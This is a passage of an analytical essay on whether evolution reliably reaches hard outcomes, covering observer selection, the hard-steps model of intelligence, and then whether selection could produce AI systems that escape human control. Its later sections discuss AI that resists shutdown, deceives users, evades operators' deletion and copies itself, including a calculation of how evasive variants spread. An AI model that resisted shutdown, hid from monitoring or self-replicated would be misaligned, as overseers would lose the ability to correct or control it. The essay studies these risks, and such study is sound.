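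*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) takes its title from the synthetic biologist John Glass, who said that "pretty much everyone" shares this view. Ireland also reports that preventing mirror life is proving harder than one might expect. Mirror versions of single molecules could lead to better medicines, so regulators have to decide where useful chemistry ends and work towards an organism begins. In *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, Cara (2026) reports that some scientists who expect mirror organisms to become possible are pushing for a ban or at least heavy restrictions.

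The United States adopted a partial ban on creating mirror organisms in July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) classifies their creation as "dangerous gain-of-function research" and prohibits federal funding for it. The prohibition does not cover all privately funded work, and the policy acknowledges that stopping such work nationwide would take further legislation. It encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt equivalent oversight, and those that don't may lose eligibility for future funding. Purely computational research remains permitted unless it involves a country, institution or person on a government list of concern. Federal agencies have until January 2027 to issue their detailed rules.

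## Does our own existence show that evolution reaches difficult outcomes?

Humans are obvious evidence for the forward argument. Evolution turned single cells into animals that build telescopes, so it seems able to reach very difficult outcomes within a few billion years. But we would have the same evidence even if such successes were extraordinarily rare.

Suppose that life exists on a million planets. Whether intelligent beings evolve on 900,000 of them or on only one, everyone who asks whether evolution reaches difficult outcomes lives on a planet where intelligent beings evolved. This is an *observation selection effect*, a bias that arises because observers can exist only under certain conditions. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that it would apply even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Lenski's group could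 see the eleven flasks without citrate users as well as the one that had them, but we know only one planet's history in detail, and it had to be one where intelligent beings evolved.

### Is our existence evidence at all?

Philosophers disagree about what we can infer from our existence. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you should reason as if you were chosen at random from all observers. All observers find that they evolved, so this discovery doesn't favour either version of the universe. Under the added *self-indication assumption*, your existence favours hypotheses with more observers, which would multiply the odds of the crowded universe over the nearly empty one by 900,000.

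A multiplier that large can outweigh almost any other evidence. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues object in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021) that the self-indication assumption would make it hard to refute a theory that every planet has an enormous number of copies on "other planes".

Whitmire argues on different grounds that our existence is informative. According to the summary in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026), Whitmire reasons that the early Earth was indistinguishable from any other lifeless Earth-like planet, so we can treat it as a representative sample. However, we study the Earth's history because we live here, and we could not have lived on a planet where life never began, so the choice of sample depended on the outcome.

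Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, propose a compromise that multiplies two probabilities. The probability that a particular observer exists rises with the number of similar observers, while the probability of being that observer falls as the total number of observers rises. The two effects largely cancel out, so having more observers does not automatically make a universe more probable. They conclude that the early appearance of life on Earth does not rule out life being very rare.

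### Carter's argument from timing

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter used the timing of our evolution as evidence of how long intelligence usually takes to evolve. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the brightening Sun will probably make it uninhabitable for complex life in roughly another billion. Carter assumed that the pace of evolution and the lifetime of the Sun depend on unrelated processes. If intelligence usually evolved in much less time than a planet has, we would expect to live on a much younger Earth. If it usually needs far more time, most planets never produce observers, and the few that do tend to produce them late. Our late arrival would also fit a typical time close to the planet's lifetime, but Carter considered that an unlikely coincidence.

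Whitmire's *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) illustrates how unusual such coincidences are. Of about 3,000 radioactive nuclides, only 1.3% have half-lives within a factor of ten of one year. This supports Carter's reasoning if the two timescales are independent, but critics deny that they are.

A *hard step* is an evolutionary transition whose expected waiting time is longer than a planet stays habitable. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) compares it to rolling two sixes in a row, which is likely in hundreds of throws but unlikely in a dozen.

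Suppose that intelligence requires two hard steps in a fixed order, and that a planet stays habitable for a time T. The first step occurs at a constant rate λ₁, and the second at a rate λ₂ once the first has happened. The chance that the first step occurs during a short interval dt is about λ₁dt. If it occurs at time t, the second has T − t left, and its chance of occurring is about λ₂(T − t). Adding up all the possible times for the first step gives

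P ≈ λ₁λ₂ ∫₀ᵀ (T − t) dt = λ₁λ₂T²/2.

Doubling the time available therefore quadruples the chance of success. With n hard steps, the chance is about λ₁λ₂…λₙTⁿ/n!, so it grows as Tⁿ.

On the planets that succeed, the steps also tend to be evenly spaced. Both rates are low and constant, so any pair of dates in the right order is about as likely as any other. The dates are therefore distributed roughly like two random points on a line of length T, which on average divide it into three equal parts. The table assumes that planets stay habitable for 6 billion years.

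| Average waits for the two steps, in billions of years | Planets that complete both | Average dates on those planets, in billions of years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 1 in 560 | about 2 and 4 |
| 100 and 10,000 | 1 in 56,000 | about 2 and 4 |
| 1 million and 1 million | 1 in 56 billion | about 2 and 4 |

Observers on a successful planet could not tell from these dates which row described their universe, or which of their two steps was harder.

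With n hard steps in a habitable period of length T, the average time left after the last step is T/(n + 1). Carter first assumed that the Earth would stay habitable for 10 billion years. We arrived about halfway through, which suggested one or two hard steps. If the habitable period is only about 6 billion years and one billion remains, the best fit is about five. Carter later proposed five, or six if life began on Mars. The candidates after the origin of life are photosynthetic bacteria, *eukaryotes* (organisms whose cells have a nucleus), sexual reproduction, large multicellular animals and humans.

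### What the dates imply about rarity

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated how long the transitions usually take, without assuming that any of them is hard. Their fullest model covers the origins of life, eukaryotes, sex and intelligence. For each transition, they considered average waits from about five minutes to 10¹⁹ years and treated every order of magnitude as equally likely. They then updated these probabilities using the dates when the transitions happened on Earth, correcting for the fact that we could observe only a history in which all of them happened.

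| Chance that a planet like Earth completes all four transitions | Probability before considering the dates | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1% | 18% | 0.03% |
| Above 1 in 10¹² | 39% | 1.4% |
| Above 1 in 10²⁴ | 71% | 11% |

The dates rule out very short waits, because intelligence would then have appeared much earlier, but not very long ones, which would leave the same record on a successful planet. The extreme figures in the table therefore depend heavily on the longest waits the researchers allowed at the start. In a version with three transitions, capping each average wait at about 40 billion years would leave a 10% probability that a planet like Earth has more than a 10% chance of success, though Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a cap unrealistically low. The analysis is good evidence that the dates are compatible with intelligence being extremely rare, but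 weaker evidence that it is that rare.

Finding a second, independent origin of life would rule out extremely long waits for life to begin, as would evidence that it began within 5 million years of the Earth becoming habitable.

The hard-steps model also leads to a prediction about red dwarf stars, which can last a trillion years, about 200 times as long as the Earth will stay habitable. With two hard steps, a planet that stayed habitable for that long would be about 40,000 times as likely as the Earth to produce observers. Since we orbit a shorter-lived star, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues infer that planets around red dwarfs must be at least 10,000 times less suitable for some other reason. Researchers may be able to test this with climate models.

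### Were the transitions really improbable?

Bains and Schulze-Makuch (2016), in *The Cosmic Zoo*, distinguish three ways in which a major innovation can arise.

- On a *critical path*, the necessary conditions take a long time to develop, but the innovation follows reliably once they exist.
- In a *random walk*, the innovation depends on a very improbable event or series of events, and may never happen. This is Carter's hard step.
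- With *many paths*, each route depends on chance, but so many routes lead to the same function that one of them will probably succeed.

How often an innovation evolved, and by what mechanism, can help distinguish these explanations. A random walk should rarely produce the same innovation twice. Repeated innovations should use similar mechanisms if they followed a critical path, and different ones if there were many paths. For example, some microbes capture light energy with chlorophyll and others with an unrelated pigment, retinal. Bains and Schulze-Makuch count at least two independent origins of this ability, and arguably four, so they attribute it to many paths. They also attribute most of the transitions after the origin of life to many paths, but leave the origin of life itself open.

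Two of their cases are less secure. Photosynthesis that releases oxygen evolved only once. Bains and Schulze-Makuch suspect that many routes led to it and that the first successful lineage blocked the others by filling the niche, but they admit that this argument is weak. For eukaryotes, they point out that many organisms have others living inside their cells, much as the ancestors of mitochondria (the structures that power eukaryotic cells) once lived inside a host. But a bacterium living inside an insect's cells is not a second origin of eukaryotes, and a complex innovation may be improbable even if each of its ingredients is common.

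Vermeij argued in 2006 that many apparently unique innovations had evolved more than once, but evidence of the other instances had disappeared. He compared 23 innovations thought to be unique with 55 that had evolved repeatedly, according to UC Davis' *Life, the Remake*. The unique ones were significantly more likely to be over 540 million years old. He found that groups that had independently evolved one of the repeated innovations fairly recently usually contained five or fewer species. Such small groups could easily die out and leave no trace.

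*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of photosynthesis, which eukaryotes acquired directly from bacteria more than once. One acquisition led to more than 500,000 species of land plants, and biologists long believed it was the only one. The amoeba *Paulinella* acquired photosynthesis separately, only about 90 to 140 million years ago, and biologists know of just three photosynthetic *Paulinella* species. If these had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly not have recognised them as a second case.

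The age of unique innovations does not by itself show that other instances of them were lost, because early evolution may have produced more unique innovations than later evolution did. In a later study of molluscs, Vermeij and Tracy Thomson found that 46 of 96 unique traits had appeared in the group's first 96 million years. UC Davis' *Evolution of New Physical Traits in Mollusks has Declined* describes this as a real slowdown in innovation. *Paulinella* shows that a second instance can be easy to miss, but it does not show that eukaryotes or oxygen-producing photosynthesis evolved more than once.

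### Waiting for oxygen

Mills and colleagues also dispute Carter's claim that nothing should have delayed us if intelligence evolves easily. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53–59% of today's oxygen level. The atmosphere did not reliably reach that level until about 400 million years ago, so humans could have lived on Earth for only the last 9% of its history. Eukaryotes and animals also need oxygen, and there was probably too little for them during the first half of Earth's history. On this view, each transition happened fairly soon after the environment allowed it, and we arrived late because the Earth changed slowly.

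Mills and colleagues propose that some transitions happened only once partly because the organisms that made them first kept others from following. *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* argues that the two existing light-capturing systems left no niche open for a third. If the first eukaryotes or the first living cells also shut out later rivals, the fact that each evolved only once is little evidence of how hard they were to evolve. Mills and colleagues present this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and do not claim to have refuted it.

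In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson grants that the environment might have delayed any of the transitions, but objects that Mills and colleagues do not explain why the gaps between them are roughly equal, or why they are about as long as the time the Earth has left. He also argues that without hard steps in our past, an extremely large barrier must lie between us and a civilisation visible across space. Mills and colleagues note that most researchers who search for alien signals do not find the silence puzzling, because they have searched so little of space.

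The even spacing is weaker evidence than Hanson suggests, because researchers use it to choose the candidates. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, lists good spacing among the requirements for a hard step. The model also predicts equal gaps only on average, and with five hard steps the standard deviation of the gaps should be about 85% of their mean. The gaps between the five most popular candidates average 0.84 billion years, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 billion, so they are more even than the model would normally produce. The match with the Earth's remaining time is harder to dismiss, because researchers did not choose the candidates to produce it.

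The oxygen explanation may also just shift the improbability to the rise of oxygen. Carter suggested in 2007 that this rise resulted from a hard step, such as the evolution of sex. Mills and colleagues think that oxygen would probably have risen eventually once organisms produced it, but they accept that if the rise was unlikely, there would still be geological hard steps.

Watson combines the two views by adding long delays to the hard steps, such as the roughly half a billion years between the first oxygen-producing photosynthesis and a lasting rise in atmospheric oxygen. The delays reduce the time available for chance events without changing the time left at the end, so fewer hard steps fit the record. He estimates two or three. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a model in which the last two transitions had to wait for oxygen. This made shorter waits more likely, but it still left a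 probability of over 60% that the chance of intelligent life is less than 1 in 10¹². The environmental explanation therefore weakens Carter's argument considerably but does not rule out hard steps.

Telescopes may eventually help settle the dispute. Watson expects to find planets with atmospheres like that of the early Earth, but probably none with an oxygen-rich atmosphere like Earth's later one. If Mills and colleagues are right, both kinds of atmosphere should be common among Earth-like planets of the right age.

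### Clever animals outside our own lineage

Shulman and Bostrom look for evidence less distorted by the selection effect. Every transition that intelligence requires must have occurred at least once among our ancestors, however improbable it was. Our existence does not require octopuses to be clever, so their intelligence is better evidence of what evolution can readily do. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny, worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large brains, good memories and tool use. Crows and elephants, whose lineages separated from ours about 300 million and 100 million years ago, also became intelligent independently.

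Such convergence makes it unlikely that evolving a fairly clever animal from one with a simple nervous system is extremely hard, but it doesn't rule out luck before the lineages split. All these animals inherited nerve cells, and perhaps other rare features that made large brains possible, from a shared ancestor. Octopus brains may also work in a way that could not evolve into anything like human intelligence.

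The gap between a clever animal and a human is harder to assess, because no other living species has crossed it. Humans may have prevented others from doing so by taking over the niche, so the lack of a second case is weak evidence of difficulty. In the hard-steps model, if there were five hard steps and the last produced humans, the other four could have happened at any time in the previous 4.5 billion years or so. The chance that any of those four happened in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees is only about 0.5%. The last step could still have happened in that period, and one hard step would be enough to make human-level intelligence rare.

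## Does the argument apply to software and AI systems?

Some authors apply the forward argument to artificial intelligence. They expect that if AI systems could spread by escaping human control, competition will sooner or later produce some that do. Hendrycks (2023) uses the phrase "Life will find a way" in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, where he warns that evolutionary pressure may subvert any safeguard inside an AI system.

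### Hendrycks's case for selfish AI

Natural selection doesn't require genes. Hendrycks relies on three conditions that Lewontin set out in 1970: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. AI systems can meet all three because companies offer different systems, base new ones on old ones and imitate whatever succeeds. Even when developers train a system from scratch, they reuse earlier designs and data.

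Hendrycks calls a system selfish if it spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. Suppose a company runs two AI systems, one that is easy to switch off and one that its daily operations depend on. The company is more likely to keep the second, so systems that are hard to remove become more common even if nobody wants that. Similarly, a system told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it. Hendrycks expects kinship and the exchange of favours to make AI systems cooperate with one another but not with humans, who would eventually have little to offer them. He compares the result to an invasive species.

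Lewontin's conditions are too weak to support this conclusion on their own. Hendrycks's examples of things that meet them include musical genres, legal systems and car designs. The conditions imply that some variants will become more common, but not which ones. The argument for expecting selfish AI therefore depends on the further claim that selfish systems do better in competition.

### Dogs, aircraft and the people who choose

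In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich (2025) dispute that claim. They draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree. In the clearest cases, variation is plentiful, inheritance is reliable, and reproductive success depends on an organism's own features. They add that such evolution usually proceeds by small, undirected changes. AI developers, by contrast, borrow ideas from rivals, replace whole designs at once and can partly predict what a change will do. Most importantly, people decide which systems to keep.

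Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions too, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because people kill aggressive dogs or prevent them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich call a population *domesticated* if people control its reproduction and *feral* if it has escaped that control. They argue that AI systems are domesticated, so selection favours whatever people want from them. Domestication removes the general reason to expect selfishness, but it doesn't make the systems safe, since people also breed fighting dogs and build weapons.

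Hendrycks anticipated part of this reply. He argues that people who choose between AI systems are often not free to choose the safest. In his example, military leaders who are sure they will lose a war unless they give AI more autonomy may accept a 10% risk of losing control of it. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition can also reward safety. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and flying has become much safer through consumer pressure, regulation and better engineering.

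The comparison with aircraft works best for traits that buyers and regulators can observe. A crash is hard to hide, but an AI system that deceives its users may look like one that serves them well. Darwin noticed a similar limit on breeders, who "can act only on external and visible characters". Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems are more opaque than aircraft. They point out that breeders bred plants and animals successfully without understanding genetics, although potato breeders sometimes produced poisonous varieties by accident.

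Boudry and Friederich also object that a system would hide selfish motives only if it already had some, so deception cannot explain where selfishness comes from. That is right, but if such motives arose by accident during training, deception could still make them harder to remove. Their argument is strong evidence against the claim that selection must produce selfish AI, but weaker evidence that people will always select against it.

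### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI*, published in *PNAS* in April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned about AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without human control. They expect ecosystem scenarios to produce cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple systems.

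Müller and colleagues doubt that humans can keep breeding AI systems safely. In passages Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, they argue that farmers select for traits such as the taste of milk, which don't affect their control over the animals. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and this could close the gap in ability that lets people stay in control. Anyone can also download, copy and modify many AI systems. A company may select for obedience, while later users select for attention-grabbing content or the ability to evade filters.

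Boudry replies that selection by many people with different aims still counts as breeding. Thousands of people bred dogs without any central plan, and their different preferences produced different breeds instead of a single selfish type. He adds that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. This shows that ability at one task need not bring a desire for power, but chess programs are a poor test of systems that can act in the world, because they have no access to anything beyond the game.

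The two sides also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which AI coding agents rewrite themselves. It picks an agent from an archive, uses a language model to create a new version and tests the result. Müller and colleagues think it is moving towards an ecosystem. Boudry objects that people chose the programming tasks used as tests, so people still determine which agents have descendants. He is right that people control the selection, but the system shows that software can already combine inheritance with variation designed by other software.

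In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry explains that he condensed his replies into a letter to *PNAS*. In the letter, published in July 2026, he calls the estimate of how close the danger is "overstated". In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues respond that people can test complex AI systems only by observing their behaviour, which may not reveal rare but catastrophic failures. Simple statistics support the point about rare failures. If a system passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the 95% confidence level. At a million uses a day, that would mean up to about 300 failures daily.

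Müller and colleagues also note that AI systems have already copied themselves in experiments, sometimes without explicit instructions. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve, but argue that it makes an ecosystem possible. Given the stakes, they want regulators to act on the worst outcome that experts consider possible. This argument supports taking precautions but doesn't show that the danger is near. The two sides are fairly close in practice, since Boudry thinks that self-replicating AI agents should probably be banned and that some will eventually go feral anyway, by accident or through malice.

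### Which premises would hold?

Checking the forward argument's premises makes the dispute easier to assess. For an AI system, the possible niche is a supply of computing power, and perhaps money, that it could use to keep running and copy itself.

| Premise | AI systems under human control | AI systems that copy themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Heritable copying | Copies are exact, but people decide which to make | Copies are exact, and the systems decide which to make |
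| Supply of variation | Developers make most changes deliberately | Systems must rewrite themselves or combine with others |
| Viable intermediates | Developers can protect unfinished versions | Every released version must survive, but a system could design several changes at once |
| Time | Depends on how often developers produce new versions | Generations could be very short |
| Incumbents | Established products compete for users | Owners and security software defend the computers |

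Designed variation could remove several limits that earlier sections described. In the pond, 10⁹ bacteria needed about 500 million generations on average to cross a fitness valley that required two mutations. A programmer who understood the problem could make both changes in one edit and never release the intermediate. Designers can also work towards a goal through changes that don't affect fitness, where selection gives no direction. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, which employs a co-author of the *PNAS* paper, adds that AI systems could pass on improvements they acquire during use, which organisms generally cannot do.

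Some searches remain hard even with a designer. Developers still use trial and error because they only partly understand large AI systems, and Boudry notes that evolutionary methods often beat deliberate design on problems with very many possible combinations. An AI acting as the designer is also a computer process, so the theoretical limits on finding peaks in the hardest landscapes apply to it too. Still, where a designer understands the problem, blind evolution's failure to find a solution is only weak evidence that design can't find one.

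Boudry and Friederich go further and suggest that intelligent systems would direct their own evolution, leaving natural selection with little influence. But selection still operates when variation is designed. If several AI systems design their own successors, the designs that spread fastest will become more common, even if none of the designers wanted that outcome.

Operators who control copying can remove a variant even if it copies itself faster than ordinary systems. Suppose a variant that is hard to switch off makes 5% more copies per round than ordinary systems, but operators find and delete 10% of its copies each round. Its numbers relative to ordinary systems are then multiplied by 1.05 × 0.90 = 0.945 each round, and fall to about 0.3% of their starting level after 100 rounds. If a second variant has the same copying advantage but is harder to detect, so that operators delete only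 2% of its copies each round, the factor is 1.05 × 0.98 = 1.029, and its relative numbers grow about 17-fold over 100 rounds.

Imperfect control can therefore eliminate one variant while favouring another that evades it. Müller and colleagues compare this to antibiotics selecting for resistant bacteria, and want humans to have complete control over AI reproduction. However, the evasive variant can spread only if it arises. If people approve every copy and can tell what they are approving, being good at hiding does not get a system copied more often.

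Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators check whether a particular system can copy itself, preserve changes across copies, generate variants, undergo selection, and reach outside resources such as cloud computers. They would also require developers to keep records of each system's ancestry. These checks would be more informative than asking whether AI in general is domesticated, because a system may have some of these properties and lack others.

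### Parasites in Tierra

The ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a virtual world in which short programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Copying errors supplied the variation. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* explains that selection favoured rapid copying, so the programs became shorter. Some then became parasites, running their neighbours' copying instructions instead of carrying their own. According to *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems*, parasites of these parasites evolved next, along with defences and cooperation.

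Ray had not written a parasite. His original programs created a niche for one by carrying copying instructions that other programs could use, and evolution filled it. *Inevitability of the emergence and persistence of genetic parasites* argues that parasites will evolve in any system of replicators. A replicator needs a signal that gets it copied, but it doesn't need to carry the instructions for the copying machinery. A variant that loses those instructions is shorter and can be copied faster. Defences against these variants reduce the fitness of the replicators that have them, so such defences never eliminate parasites permanently.

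Tierra is good evidence that selfish behaviour can evolve in software without anyone intending it. But a parasite evolves partly by losing instructions, which is much easier than acquiring a complex skill. In the later Avida experiments, programs evolved the hardest operation only when simpler ones also earned rewards. Tierra therefore doesn't show that software would evolve the ability to break into other computers or outwit its owners.

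Ray designed Tierra to suit evolution, mainly by preventing programs from overwriting one another's memory. He did this because mutations had produced too many unstable programs in an earlier system by Steen Rasmussen. Most ordinary software isn't designed to tolerate random changes to its code, which often stop it from working. Ray also supplied the first self-copying program, so Tierra is not evidence of how readily other software would begin to copy itself.

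### Four decades of computer viruses

Computer viruses have spread between real machines since the 1980s without anyone approving each copy. Boudry calls them the closest analogue to feral AI. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* says the viruses of the 1980s copied themselves but did not evolve. Boudry and Friederich regard most computer viruses as only marginally Darwinian because their copies do not vary. New kinds come mainly from people writing them. Some viruses change their own code to avoid detection, but this usually disguises them without giving them new abilities.

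The forward argument evidently requires useful heritable variation as well as an open niche and a huge number of copies. Computer viruses have hardly any such variation, so the founding rate stays close to zero however many computers they infect. For the same reason, the lack of viruses that have evolved complex new abilities is weak evidence that software can't evolve them. An AI system that could copy itself and also improve its own code would supply the missing variation.

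Boudry draws a more reassuring lesson from the same history. Attackers and defenders have competed for decades without either side winning permanently or causing a true catastrophe, and he expects security experts to contain feral AI with the help of obedient AI systems. The record shows that incumbents can defend their resources against newcomers, but mostly against programs that could not invent new attacks. Boudry also observes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, though he acknowledges that our ancestors wiped out several large animals. He attributes those extinctions to our ancestors being much more intelligent than the animals, and expects feral AI to face more capable opponents.

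### How long is "eventually"?

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen's *substrate needs convergence* argument concerns a later stage, when machines maintain and reproduce themselves without people. As the machines replace their parts, small differences arise, and those that help the parts last or spread will tend to accumulate, whatever goals the designers chose. Machines need different conditions from humans; oxygen, for example, can corrode their metal parts. Landry and Ellen conclude that self-sustaining machines would eventually change the environment to suit themselves and make it unliveable for us. They argue that no control system could detect and correct every harmful change indefinitely.

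Even if this is right, it doesn't tell us how long the process would take. If the chance of an irreversible failure of control were 10% a year, the average wait would be ten years, but at one in a billion a year it would be a billion years. Failure would eventually happen in both cases, but they call for very different responses.

If the risk falls quickly enough, failure may never happen, just as a shrinking population may never produce a founder. For example, if the risk is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that, the yearly risks add up to 2%, so the chance that control ever fails is below 2%. Machines could reduce the risk by checking each copy of their instructions against the original and discarding any that differ, which would leave selection with little heritable variation to act on. Landry and Ellen's argument relies on variation also arising in hardware and in how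 parts interact, where such checks are harder. To turn it into a forecast, they would have to estimate how often harmful variants arise, how much faster those variants spread, and how many the machines would fail to correct.
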